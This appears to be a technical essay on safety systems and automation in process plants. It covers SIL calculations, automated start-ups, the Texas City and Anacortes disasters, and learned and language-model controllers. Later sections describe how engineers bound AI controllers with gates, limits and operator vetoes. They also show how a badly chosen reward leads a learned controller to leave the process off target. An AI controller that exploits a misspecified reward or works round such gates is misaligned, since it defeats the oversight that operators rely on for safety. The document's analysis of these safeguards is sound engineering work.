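HSE published *Programmable Electronic Systems in safety related applications*, its guidance on computers in safety systems, in 1987. Companies that followed it would assess the hazards, identify what the system must do about them and decide how safe it had to be. They would then design the system, audit it against a checklist and confirm that it met the specification. Margetts wrote that year that a programmable system in a high-risk use must be at least as safe as a system without software. About three and a half years later, Jones complained that companies had probably not followed these steps in many of the incidents HSE had examined.

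By then the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) was drafting standards on the same subject, which led to IEC 61508. This standard covers electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in all industries. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet write in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* that HSE's control specialists contributed strongly to it. The standard applies to a system's whole life, from the study of hazards through specification and design to operation and later changes. It therefore includes the stages where most of HSE's 34 incidents had their causes. It also tells organisations to consider setting up procedures for analysing hazardous incidents. Drafts existed before HSE published its study of the 34 incidents, so the study supported the standard's approach but did not originate it.

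IEC 61511 applies the same principles to the process industries. It requires designers to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety functions. HSE likewise treats a control system's failure as a possible cause of an accident, rather than treating the control system as a protection against one. Designers may not assume that an ordinary control system will fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years.

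Both standards use safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how reliable a safety function must be. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the levels are:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The safety integrity level (SIL) applies to the complete function, including the sensor, logic and valve. A supplier may sell a sensor certified for SIL 2, but the function will not reach SIL 2 if the valve sticks 1 time in 20. Higher levels also require more fault tolerance in the hardware and stricter methods for writing software, because nobody can calculate the probability of a specification error as they can the probability that a worn valve will fail.

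The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third. Voting on Part 7 is scheduled to close on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. The draft of Part 1 clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*. VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026) is a complete set of IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries. The set is dated June 2026, but its individual parts may be older.

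Regulators can use the standards to judge whether a plant has met its legal duties, although the standards are not themselves laws. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board asked for overfill protection that complied with IEC 61511 and expected regulators to treat its recommendations as the legal minimum.

### How reliable the shutdown must be

The level a function needs depends on how often a hazard arises and what other protection exists. Suppose a fault that could burst the example column occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. The operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. The company will accept a burst no more than 2 times in a million years. If p is the chance that the shutdown function fails when needed, then:

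0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × p = 0.000002

The first three numbers multiply to 0.0001, so p is 0.02. The function may fail 1 time in 50, which requires SIL 1.

Now suppose the fault that starts the trouble also disables the operator's alarm, perhaps because the pressure controller and the alarm use the same sensor. The operator's response no longer counts, and the calculation becomes:

0.1 × 0.01 × p = 0.000002

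The answer is 0.002, so the function may fail only 1 time in 500, which requires SIL 2. If the company had missed the shared sensor and installed a function that failed 1 time in 50, the column would burst 20 times in a million years, ten times the target. An alarm flood could have a similar effect.

The relief valve has an even larger effect on how reliable the shutdown function must be. Margetts notes that very reliable instruments can replace some relief valves, which need somewhere safe to discharge. Without the relief valve, but with a working alarm, the column's shutdown function would have to fail no more than 1 time in 5,000, which is SIL 3. If the fault also disabled the alarm, the limit would be 1 in 50,000, or SIL 4. In Britain, HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports* calls for detailed inspection wherever a safety instrumented system is the only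 means of reducing a risk.

A company then has to keep the function as reliable as the calculation assumes. A shutdown valve may stand open for years, and if it seizes, nobody will notice until a test or an emergency. If hidden faults of this kind occur at a steady rate, the average chance that the function is faulty when needed is about:

p = faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

If the shutdown system develops one hidden fault in 25 years on average and is tested every year, the chance that it fails when needed is 0.04 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.02, which just meets the original target of 1 in 50. To reach 1 in 500 with the same equipment, technicians would have to test it about every five weeks. The company would probably do better to install a second valve or more reliable sensors.

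The test must also cover the whole function, because testing only the logic would miss a seized valve or a plugged tap. HSE recommends end-to-end tests and, where it is safe, running them under the conditions expected in a real trip. At Buncefield the periodic tests left the switch disabled, so testing it more often would not have made the tank safer.

Time on bypass also counts towards the allowed chance of failure. If the column's shutdown function is bypassed for one week a year, it is unavailable about 1 time in 52. Added to the hidden faults, this raises the chance of failure from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 26, and the expected number of bursts in a million years from 2 to almost 4. A supervisor who authorises the bypass can avoid most of this risk by scheduling the work for a week when the column is shut down.

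## Automating start-ups, shutdowns and other procedures

A safety system can stop a plant in seconds, but restarting it takes hours of work on valves, pumps and heaters. Operators kept this work long after software had taken over steady running. Wilkins and Tennant's *Managing Infrequent Operational Procedures Is Critical to Safe Process Manufacturing* reports that operators at many plants still take manual control to start a unit or change the product grade, and return the unit to automatic control once it is stable. These periods are also dangerous. In 1996 the oil company Amoco analysed 15 years of its operations and found that incidents were 10 times more likely during start-ups than in normal running, according to the CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007).

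### Why people kept the start-up

A model of a running plant is of little use for starting a cold one. Extra steam warms the tray within minutes when the example column is running, but in a cold column the first steam heats only metal and liquid, and the tray does not respond until vapour reaches it. A predictive controller using the running model would treat the missing temperature rise as an error and keep adding steam.

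Engineers also choose instruments for normal conditions. At BP's Texas City refinery, the level transmitter on one 170-foot distillation tower covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom. If the liquid rose above that span during a start-up, operators had no ready way to tell how much the tower held.

Many steps take place outside the control room. Where a plant lacks sensors and powered valves, people have to read instruments and move equipment by hand, as ARC Advisory Group's *Digital Industrial Operations Procedures Complement ISA106 Applications* points out. Lydon writes in *ISA-106, Procedures for Automating Continuous Process Operations* that even starting a spare pump normally involves someone at the equipment who can check it or intervene.

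Wilkins and Tennant add that some companies thought a yearly operation was not worth programming, and that few had documented their procedures well enough for a programmer to follow. At an acrylic acid unit that the chemical company Evonik often shut down for cleaning, manual start-ups took between 2.5 and almost 5 hours. Wilkins and Tennant, who work for the supplier Yokogawa, report that the automated procedure matched or beat the best operators every time. The benefit depends on how often a unit starts. If automation saves an hour and a half per start-up, a unit that starts 20 times a year gains 30 hours a year, while one that starts every second year gains an average of 45 minutes a year.

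### States, conditions and holds

In procedural automation, software carries out the steps that take a plant from one state to another, or guides people through them. Morgan, in *Automating procedures in the continuous process*, describes a program with six states: stopped, ready to start, starting, production, stopping and fault. The plant is always in exactly one state and moves to the next only when certain conditions are met, such as a temperature reaching its target or an operator acknowledging a prompt.

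Each task within a state has a command that starts it, an action, and a check that the action worked. A person or a computer can do any of these. For example, software might open a valve and prompt an outside operator to confirm that it moved, or the operator might open it by hand while the software checks the flow.

If something goes wrong, Morgan's program can switch to the fault state and stay there until it receives a recovery command. It then prepares the plant for another start, perhaps by draining poor product or flushing a pipe.

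The state can determine which trips are active as well as which alarms. Morgan describes a reaction that needed a higher temperature trip during start-up than in production, as well as a limit on how fast the temperature could change. The safety system switched between the two sets of limits automatically, so operators did not have to bypass a trip during a stressful start-up and remember to restore it afterwards.

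### Starting the example column

Suppose the base of the column holds 5 tonnes of liquid when full. An invented start-up might go as follows:

| Step | Action | Who acts | Condition for moving on | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Open the hand valves on the feed and product lines | Outside operator | Board operator enters that every valve is open | Column stays stopped |
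| 2. Cool | Start the condenser's cooling water | Software | Steady water flow for two minutes | Stop the pump and sound an alarm |
| 3. Fill | Add feed at 10 tonnes per hour | Software | Level reads 50% and agrees with the flows to within 10 points | Close the feed valve and hold |
| 4. Heat | Restart the feed, open the bottom outlet and raise the steam by 1 tonne per hour every ten minutes | Software, once the operator confirms | Tray stays at its target for 15 minutes | Cut the steam, close the feed valve and hold |
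| 5. Run | Send the product to its normal tank | Software, once the operator confirms the laboratory result | Flows and temperatures are steady | Send the product to a tank for reprocessing |

In step 3, the software compares the level gauge's reading with the level calculated from the amount of feed added. Filling the base to 50% takes 2.5 tonnes of feed and 15 minutes. If the gauge sticks at 45%, the calculated level passes 55% after 16.5 minutes and the software closes the feed valve. Without this comparison, it would keep filling the column while it waited for a reading of 50%.

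As with Kletz's reactor, the safe response depends on the stage. Closing the feed valve is enough while the column is cold, but during heating the steam must be shut off too.

The operator can veto steps 4 and 5 by withholding confirmation. The engineers' conditions settle the rest.

### What ISA-88 and ISA-106 call these arrangements

The International Society of Automation (ISA) has separate standards for procedures in batch and continuous plants, and ISA-106 covers the continuous ones. The co-chairs of its committee, Wray and Nazer, write in *Automating continuous process operations* (2018) that one aim is to let operators run a unit as a whole instead of handling each device.

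The committee's first technical report, ISA's *Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations* (2013), describes "automation styles" from manual to fully automated. Morgan names the three styles and illustrates them with a reactor whose stirrer must start once the contents are hot. In the "manual" style, the operator presses a button. In the "computer assisted" style, the control system reports that the temperature is right and waits for the operator to acknowledge. In the "fully automated" style, the control system starts the stirrer itself. In these terms, step 1 on the column is manual, steps 2 and 3 are fully automated, and steps 4 and 5 are computer assisted.

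In the full standard, which ISA (2023) published ten years later, "automation style" instead means either state-based or sequence-based control. State-based control covers the whole cycle from start-up to shutdown and back, with only one step active at a time in each module of the program. Sequence-based control translates a written operating procedure directly into commands. The standard still divides work between people and computers, but does so for each task. Pupena (2024), in *Methods of the ISA-106 Standard on Procedure Automation for Continuous Process Operations*, explains that either an operator or a computer can perform a task, and either can verify it.

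ISA-88, the older standard for batch plants, dates from 1995, according to Yokogawa's *ISA-88 and Modular Automation*. The standard divides a procedure into reusable blocks called phases. A recipe developer groups phases into operations, arranges the operations for each unit in a unit recipe, and then combines the unit recipes in a master recipe. In a system that Electricity and Control (2024) describes, the developer does this by dragging and dropping blocks on a screen.

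Under ISA-88, someone who knows the process can rearrange a procedure's steps without changing the controller's program. Under ISA-106, as Pupena reads it, changing a procedure means changing that program, which is difficult while a continuous plant is running. An operator who finds a better order for the steps therefore needs an engineer to implement it.

### Texas City, 23 March 2005

The Texas City tower separated raffinate, a hydrocarbon mixture, into light and heavy products. On 23 March 2005, operators were starting it manually after a month of maintenance. The written procedure required them to fill the base until the level transmitter read 50%, and to set the outlet valve to automatic so that heavy product flowed to storage. The procedure then called for raising the temperature of the liquid returning from the furnace to 275 °F, by no more than 50 °F an hour.

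The night shift filled the tower to a reading of 99%. One alarm sounded at 72%, but an independent alarm that should have sounded at about 78% did not. The shift then paused the start-up, a step not covered by the procedure, and left only a brief log entry. In the morning, after a confused exchange about which storage tanks were full, the day board operator believed that heavy product should not go to storage and closed the outlet valve. Feed resumed at 9:51 a.m. and soon reached 20,000 barrels a day, but for three hours almost nothing left the tower.

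By 1:04 p.m. the level reading had fallen from 97% to 78%, while the liquid had risen to 158 feet. The transmitter measured the buoyancy of a body hanging in the liquid. Once the liquid covered that body completely, the reading depended only on the liquid's density, so it fell as the liquid warmed and became less dense. CSB found that nobody had calibrated the transmitter for this liquid at operating temperature. The board operator expected the level to fall during heating, so the falling reading seemed normal.

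The operator began to open the outlet valve at 12:42, too late to prevent the overflow. The hot liquid leaving the tower warmed the incoming feed through a heat exchanger, and the tower's contents expanded further. At 1:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top and the relief valves opened. They sent about 52,000 gallons towards a drum whose stack was open to the air, and liquid shot out of the stack. The vapour ignited at 1:20, most likely when an idling truck backfired. The explosion killed 15 contract workers in and around trailers, some only 121 feet from the drum, and injured 180 people.

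Operators routinely departed from the procedure in this way. In 15 of the 19 start-ups since April 2000, including this one, the level rose above the transmitter's range. The level often swung widely, and operators kept it high because losing the level could damage the furnace. Managers had not updated the procedure to deal with this. The board operator was also responsible for two other units, and BP had estimated that running all three in steady conditions took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift.

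### What an automated sequence would have changed

Software following the written procedure would have stopped filling at 50%, while the transmitter was still within range, and limited the heating rate. It would also have shown the day shift which steps were complete. If the software had required the outlet valve to be open before heating, it could have stopped the start-up after the misunderstanding about the tanks.

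A badly chosen condition would have failed. If the software had required some flow out of the tower before heating, a false reading would have met the requirement, because the flow meter showed about 4,100 barrels a day leaving while the outlet valve was closed.

Comparing the flows into and out of the tower would have worked better. Even with the false reading, the meters showed 15,900 more barrels a day entering than leaving, or about 27,800 gallons an hour. The tower held roughly 910 gallons per foot of height, so the level should have been rising by about 30 feet an hour, but the transmitter showed it falling. The operators could have noticed this contradiction too, but the two flows were on different screens.

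A supervisor had told technicians to stop testing alarms because the unit was starting up, then initialled the procedure as if the tests were complete. A computer-assisted step would have accepted the same false confirmation unless the software required evidence of each test, such as a signal from the alarm itself.

Software would also have repeated the procedure's mistakes. Morgan writes, "If a procedure can be documented, it can be automated," and that includes bad procedures. The Texas City procedure gave no method for handling swings in level. If the software had aimed for 50% and a swing had emptied the base, the furnace could have shut down. Operators would probably then have returned to manual control, as they had in earlier start-ups. Engineers would have had to work out how to handle the swings before automating the procedure, and then test the solution. Robinson (2023) reports in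 *ISA-106* that the ISA-106 committee turned to a technical report on using simulation for such tests after publishing the 2023 standard.

The tower also lacked an automatic shutdown for high level. Such a shutdown would have needed its own working sensor, because the independent alarm switch had jammed. Nine months later, a tower overfilled during a start-up at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, after a newly installed level transmitter failed. Liquid reached the fuel gas system, and flames shot out of two furnaces.

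### The Anacortes coker fire

Operators at Texas City departed from a procedure, but some abnormal states have no procedure to follow. CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 safety bulletin, describes a fire at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington. The refinery's delayed coker turned tar-like oil into lighter fuels and left solid coke in tall drums. Operators normally cooled a full drum with steam and then water before opening it to remove the coke.

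On 24 November 1998, a storm cut the power when one drum was only about 7% full. Power returned after two hours, but steam took another ten. By then tar had started to solidify in the pipe, and operators could not inject steam by the normal route. After a similar interruption in 1996, they had cooled a partly filled drum with water, and a torrent of water, oil and coke had poured out when they opened it. Investigators had recommended a written procedure for such drums, but nobody completed it.

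The supervisor remembered the earlier incident and had the night shift leave the drum to cool without water. The next morning its bottom flange felt cool, and sensors on the outside wall read about 230 °F, compared with 800 °F for a typical full drum. The supervisor and operators decided it was safe to open after injecting some steam through a hose. But only the material near the wall had cooled. When they lowered the bottom cover, about 37 hours after the loss of power and steam began, hot vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

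An automated version of the normal cycle would probably have stopped when the steam failed to flow. Stopping would have been useful, but people would still have had to decide what to do next. If engineers had added a branch that allowed the drum to be opened below 250 °F, the misleading temperature reading would have met that condition. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that the drum needed weeks to cool.

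The same bulletin describes a one-off job at a detergent chemical plant in Baltimore in October 1998. A shift supervisor left a one-line instruction to clear a blocked reactor with steam. The supervisor meant a short burst, but the night shift applied steam continuously, and the reactor exploded, injuring four people. A programmed step would have specified how long to apply the steam, but a plant is unlikely to write a program for a job it expects to do once.

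CSB noted that neither case was an emergency that required a quick decision. It recommended that people with operating, safety and engineering experience review such deviations, and that the approval needed depend on the risk. In a state-based system, engineers could apply this by letting the shift put the plant on hold but requiring the reviewers to approve the recovery command.

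## Learned controllers and autonomous operation

Engineers automate a start-up by writing down every step and the condition for moving to the next. A learned controller's rule instead comes from training, usually by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulator and learns to choose those that earn the most reward. The best-documented example in a chemical plant is a distillation column in Japan, where operators had been moving two valves by hand because neither PID loops nor predictive control worked.

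### How a controller learns

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, explain the method with a process that has a temperature and a concentration. Together these two values form the state. An action is a setting the controller can change, such as the coolant flow. A reward scores the result, and the policy is the rule that picks an action for each state. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward:

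r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. (Bloor and colleagues minimise a cost, which is the same calculation with the signs reversed.)

One common method estimates a value, Q, for every action in every state. If each action has a predictable result, then:

Q(state, action) = reward + γ × (highest Q available in the next state)

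Suppose the example column's tray is either on target or 1 °C too cool, and the controller can hold the steam or raise it by 0.5 tonnes per hour, which puts a cool tray back on target by the next step. The controller loses 1 point for every step that ends off target and 0.2 points for every change in the steam. With the tray on target, holding costs nothing, so the best Q there is 0. If γ is 0.9, the values for a cool tray are:

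raise the steam: −0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2

hold the steam: −1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −1.18

The controller starts without these numbers. It tries both actions many times, correcting its estimates after each attempt until they settle. From then on, it raises the steam whenever the tray is cool. It needs only the simulator's responses, not an equation for how steam affects temperature.

The controller's behavior depends heavily on the reward the engineers choose. If they had set a 12-point penalty for changing the steam, raising it would score −12, while holding it forever would score −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − …, which adds up to −10. The controller would leave the tray too cool indefinitely because doing so would score higher. In Yokogawa (2023), Takamitsu Matsubara, whose institute developed the algorithm used in Japan together with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement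 learning.

Learned controllers are trained in a simulator because they learn by trial and error, and an untrained controller might flood the trays of a real column many times before it learned not to. But if the simulator models flooding incorrectly, the controller learns a rule that fits the simulator and not the real column. Bloor and colleagues describe a persistent gap between success in simulation and use in industry, and suggest that one reason may be the very large number of trials many algorithms need.

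### What engineers can inspect and guarantee

A predictive controller recalculates its plan at every cycle, and an engineer can inspect its step responses, the temperatures it predicts and the limit that is constraining it. A learned policy is worked out during training, and in operation it only converts measurements into a setting. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, notes that the evidence for such a policy is concentrated in its numerical weights, so it can at best be audited after the fact. Engineers can still test the policy on a thousand plant states, but the results only show how it behaves in those states.

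Bloor and colleagues also point out that predictive control handles limits explicitly, whereas standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a policy will respect them, in training or afterwards. A common remedy is to restrict violations on average, but most plants need limits to hold at every moment. A policy allowed to exceed a pressure limit 1% of the time could do so for 36 seconds in every hour, or for three and a half days in a row once a year.

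Limits on actions are easy to enforce, which narrows the gap between learned policies and predictive controllers. Ordinary software between the policy and the valve can block any opening above 60%, regardless of how the policy chose it. Limits on results, such as a temperature or a level, are harder for both kinds of controller. A predictive controller keeps a column from flooding only as well as its model predicts flooding, but it does compare a forecast with the limit before each move. A plain learned policy makes no forecast, so it needs a separate check.

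### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

The column at Yokkaichi separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. According to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves there about every 15 minutes. They had to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

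The company chose this column because conventional methods had failed on it. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager in its production technology department, said the team did not want to replace PID or advanced control where they already worked well. The team wanted a task with frequent operator actions, a clear objective and useful data.

The project began in August 2020 with a government subsidy. According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first built a simulator from the plant's design information, then trained the algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), on it. Control Global adds that the simulator used actual plant data. Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?* reports that FKDPP learns in just 30 trials and that it can learn directly from operational data without a pre-built model, although engineers built a simulator first at Yokkaichi.

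Engineers then tested the trained controller on past data to see whether its control was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They also checked stability and product quality on live data, and asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they found its behaviour hard to explain or the energy benefit unclear, they retrained it.

For the next six months the controller only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. At one round of recommendations every 15 minutes, that would be about 17,500 rounds. Like Phister's trial period in the 1950s, this tested the controller's choices as well as its model, but it lasted months instead of days or weeks. The companies' accounts don't include the number of recommendations operators rejected, which would have been the most useful number from the trial.

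The controller then moved the valves itself from 17 January to 21 February 2022. In those 35 days (840 hours), operators never took over manually and no product was off-specification. This is a short period for judging how often a rare event occurs. If takeovers happened at random once every 12 days on average, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 35 days.

The operators' restraint also contributed to that record. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI. It was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The operators had the right to stop it, but some evidently felt they should ask first, which takes longer than pressing a key.

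The five powers that make up control authority were divided as follows:

| Power | Who or what held it at Yokkaichi |
|---|---|
| Recommending a setting | Learned controller |
| Acting on the two valves | Learned controller |
| Setting limits | Engineers, through rules outside the learned controller |
| Vetoing | Operators, who could stop the controller |
| Acting in an emergency | Operators and the existing interlocks and shutdown systems |

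The existing alarms also stayed active, and the companies planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned. Sakura said the key principle was that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

The controller resumed operation after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023. In its first year it handled a seasonal temperature range of about 40 °C. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, but later reported that a new, more stable version had begun operating in April 2022, after the shutdown. The case is therefore not clear evidence that an unchanged model can keep working after a plant is modified. Sakura said in 2026 that the controller had run for more than four years without model-related problems.

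The companies report a steam saving of about 40% compared with manual control. According to a footnote in Yokogawa's 2023 announcement, this applies only to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that had been 2 of the 10 tonnes per hour on the example column, a 40% saving would be 0.8 tonnes per hour, or 8% of the total. The figure also compares two different periods, so other changes at the plant may have contributed, and it doesn't show how a learned controller would compare with a working predictive controller.

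Nearly all of this evidence comes from the supplier and its customer, ENEOS Materials. The percentages are less persuasive than ENEOS Materials' decisions to keep the controller running for years and to seek to use the method in its polymerisation plant. It would probably not do either if operators constantly had to intervene to control the column.

The companies give too little attention to how the fallback differs from that of earlier automation. When a supervisory computer failed in 1960, an ordinary controller held the last setpoint. At Yokkaichi, staff say they can stop the AI and "go back to normal DCS operation", but for these two valves normal operation meant a person adjusting them every 15 minutes. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators used to practise 96 times a day and now hardly practise. One employee put the current model's reliability at 100%. In Muir and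 Moray's experiments, that kind of trust was associated with less monitoring.

### Google's data centres, from advice to control

The cooling systems in Google's data centres have pumps, valves and setpoints like those in process plants, and Google handed control of them to software in a similar sequence of steps. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommended action would not break an operating limit. In a live test, the energy used for cooling fell by 40% while the data centre followed the recommendations.

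*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators asked for the software to control the cooling directly because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 1959, Phister had made much the same case for closing the loop. The new system reads the plant every five minutes and sends its chosen actions straight to the local control system.

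Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, most of which would have been familiar to a control engineer in 1970. Operators define limits and can leave AI control at any time. The local control system checks each instruction against its own limits. If the AI violates a constraint, the system makes an automatic, bumpless transfer to a neutral state, with conventional rules as a backup. The less familiar mechanism is an estimate of uncertainty, which the system uses to discard low-confidence actions.

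Google also confined the software to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for safety. The improvement over past performance, measured by the energy needed per unit of cooling, was 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later. The earlier 40% figure came from a test of a different system and used a different measure, so these results don't show that direct control saved less than advice.

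Sources disagree on whether this was reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller was not a form of predictive control. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, describe their algorithm in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* as reinforcement learning and as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

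The state in their system is 50 measurements and the action is 12 settings. The reward is the energy used in five minutes, with a minus sign. Every five minutes the software generates 100,000 permitted actions, and neural networks predict the energy use and 24 constrained readings for each. It throws out an action if, for any of those readings,

predicted value + α × uncertainty > limit

where α sets how cautious it is. It then usually picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy, after a similar allowance for uncertainty, and occasionally tries another to learn from the result. Suppose chilled water must stay below 7 °C and α is 2. An action with a predicted peak of 6.5 °C and an uncertainty of 0.2 passes, at 6.9. One with a lower predicted peak of 6.4 °C but an uncertainty of 0.4 fails, at 7.2.

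Much like a predictive controller, this controller makes forecasts and compares them with limits, but it learns to forecast from data. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that it always keeps its settings within limits but keeps the plant's readings within limits only if its predictions are right. They also retrained the networks every day, so the controller running in a given week differed slightly from the one engineers had approved the week before.

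Their trials give cleaner evidence of savings than the results from ENEOS or Google's own buildings. In one method, they alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one, so that both faced similar weather. The learned controller used 9% less energy on a university campus and 13% less in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These savings are much smaller than 40%, and they were measured against working automation.

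### Projects in 2025 and 2026

The largest recent project in a process plant is at Fadhili in Saudi Arabia, where Aramco uses an amine solvent to remove hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running this operation directly. Yokogawa calls them "AI agents", but they are built with reinforcement learning and are not language models. The companies trained the controllers in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control and safety functions. In initial results, the operation used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Yokogawa said a detailed evaluation was still under way.

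ACHEMA's *From control loop to learning system*, a 2026 trend report from the chemical industry's trade fair, collects other projects under the heading of autonomy. They differ a good deal in how much the software may do:

| Project | What the software does | Reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Aramco, Fadhili | Controls gas treatment | Closed loop, under evaluation |
| Covestro, Dormagen | Runs a polyester line, including planning and logistics | Closed loop since June 2024 |
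| SOCAR Carbamide | Controls a fertiliser plant | Closed loop, with 21% higher throughput |
| Aramco, Hawiyah | Supports decisions | Advice, with autonomous action as a long-term aim |
| Evonik and Siemens | Observes and advises, then acts within limits | Pilots |
| BASF | Moves a "high double-digit number" of plants towards autonomy | Company statement |

ACHEMA does not explain how much of SOCAR's control is learned and how much is conventional, so the gain in throughput can't be credited to machine learning.

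Evonik and Siemens announced their partnership in March 2026. Henrik Hahn, Evonik's chief digital transformation officer, says in Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* that new functions will start in "observe/advisory modes" and later act within defined safety boundaries. He wants to prove them at a type of plant that Evonik operates in several places, so the company can repeat the work. This plan addresses the main weakness of the ENEOS result, which is that a company can learn little from one column about the cost of doing the next fifty. In a Schneider Electric survey, executives named upfront investment as the biggest barrier.

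Other suppliers' software only advises operators. RoviSys, which installs industrial control systems, trains its software on simulations built from plant records and on weeks of interviews with experienced operators. The recommendations appear on a display beside the operator's usual screen. In Chemical Processing's *AI on the Plant Floor Is Not What You Think It Is* (2026), Bryan DeBois of RoviSys describes a glass-bottle maker that couldn't understand why the software recommended adjusting a plunger. A worker with 20 years' experience tried it, and the bottle met specification. If the advice had been wrong, a few bottles would have been wasted. DeBois also tells customers to keep generative AI, including language models, away from the plant floor for now.

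### Language models in simulated control rooms

Researchers have begun to test language models on deciding what to do when something breaks, a task that learned controllers don't handle. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) observe that recovery from faults still relies heavily on operators, especially where no one has programmed a response. They propose letting a language model plan the recovery, provided separate software checks every action before it reaches the plant.

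*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) tested language models on a simulated reactor and distillation column with eight control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the models could not bypass. Each of the 20 scenarios had one or more faults, such as a failed pump. When nobody intervened, the plant stopped in 18 of them, at a notional cost of $399,000. Three of the four models, when combined with some form of checking, reduced the number of stops to between five and eight and recovered 52% to 66% of the loss.

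With the fourth and weakest model, how often the plant stopped depended heavily on how the model's actions were checked. The plant stopped 13 times without checks. Fixed rules about which actions were allowed in which circumstances reduced this to seven, but having a language model judge the actions instead raised it to 15. In four scenarios where the condenser lost its cooling, no single permitted action could have kept the plant running.

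These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. The baseline was no intervention at all, whereas a real plant would have a trained operator at the console. The simulation used for checking was also identical to the simulated plant, so its forecasts had no model error. However, all four models were small, and the best models of late 2026 might well do better.

Rosenthal's simulation tests a language model against a strong baseline, a predictive controller working alone. The language model set new composition targets for a 40-stage column every five minutes, and a predictive controller carried them out. When the column had to reach targets away from its usual operating point, the accumulated error in the best group of cases was at most about 36% of the error with the predictive controller alone. When the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances, the error was about ten times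 as large. Rosenthal concludes that predictive control should remain the default for steady regulation, with a language model used only where the plant needs a new plan.

Rosenthal also added a gate that simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any proposal from the model that would break one of nine limits. In one large set of runs, the gate intervened 590 times, 534 of them because the product specification sat exactly on a safety limit, so that even a sensible proposal could be blocked over a tiny deviation. Operators whose controller kept refusing reasonable requests would soon look for a way round it, so engineers have to choose the limits and targets together.

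### Autonomy scales written for plants

Companies often describe such projects with a numbered scale. Gamer and colleagues proposed one for industrial plants in 2020, and *IOGRUCloud* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) describes it as having six levels. At level 0, people do everything without assistance. At levels 1 and 2, people give the system its setpoints or goals and remain responsible throughout. At level 3, they confirm the system's proposals or act as the fallback. At level 4, the system has full control in certain situations, and people may supervise. At level 5, the plant can operate in all situations with nobody present.

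ARC Advisory Group has a similar scale, which Chemical Processing summarises. The last column follows from the descriptions:

| Level | What the automation does | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 1 | Supports decisions | Every decision |
| 2 | Holds variables at their targets | Targets, faults and changes of state |
| 3 | Corrects defined abnormal conditions within programmed limits | Conditions nobody defined |
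| 4 | Makes certain decisions alone, such as starting a standby pump | Other decisions, and watching the notices it sends |
| 5 | Runs a largely self-directing plant | Very little |

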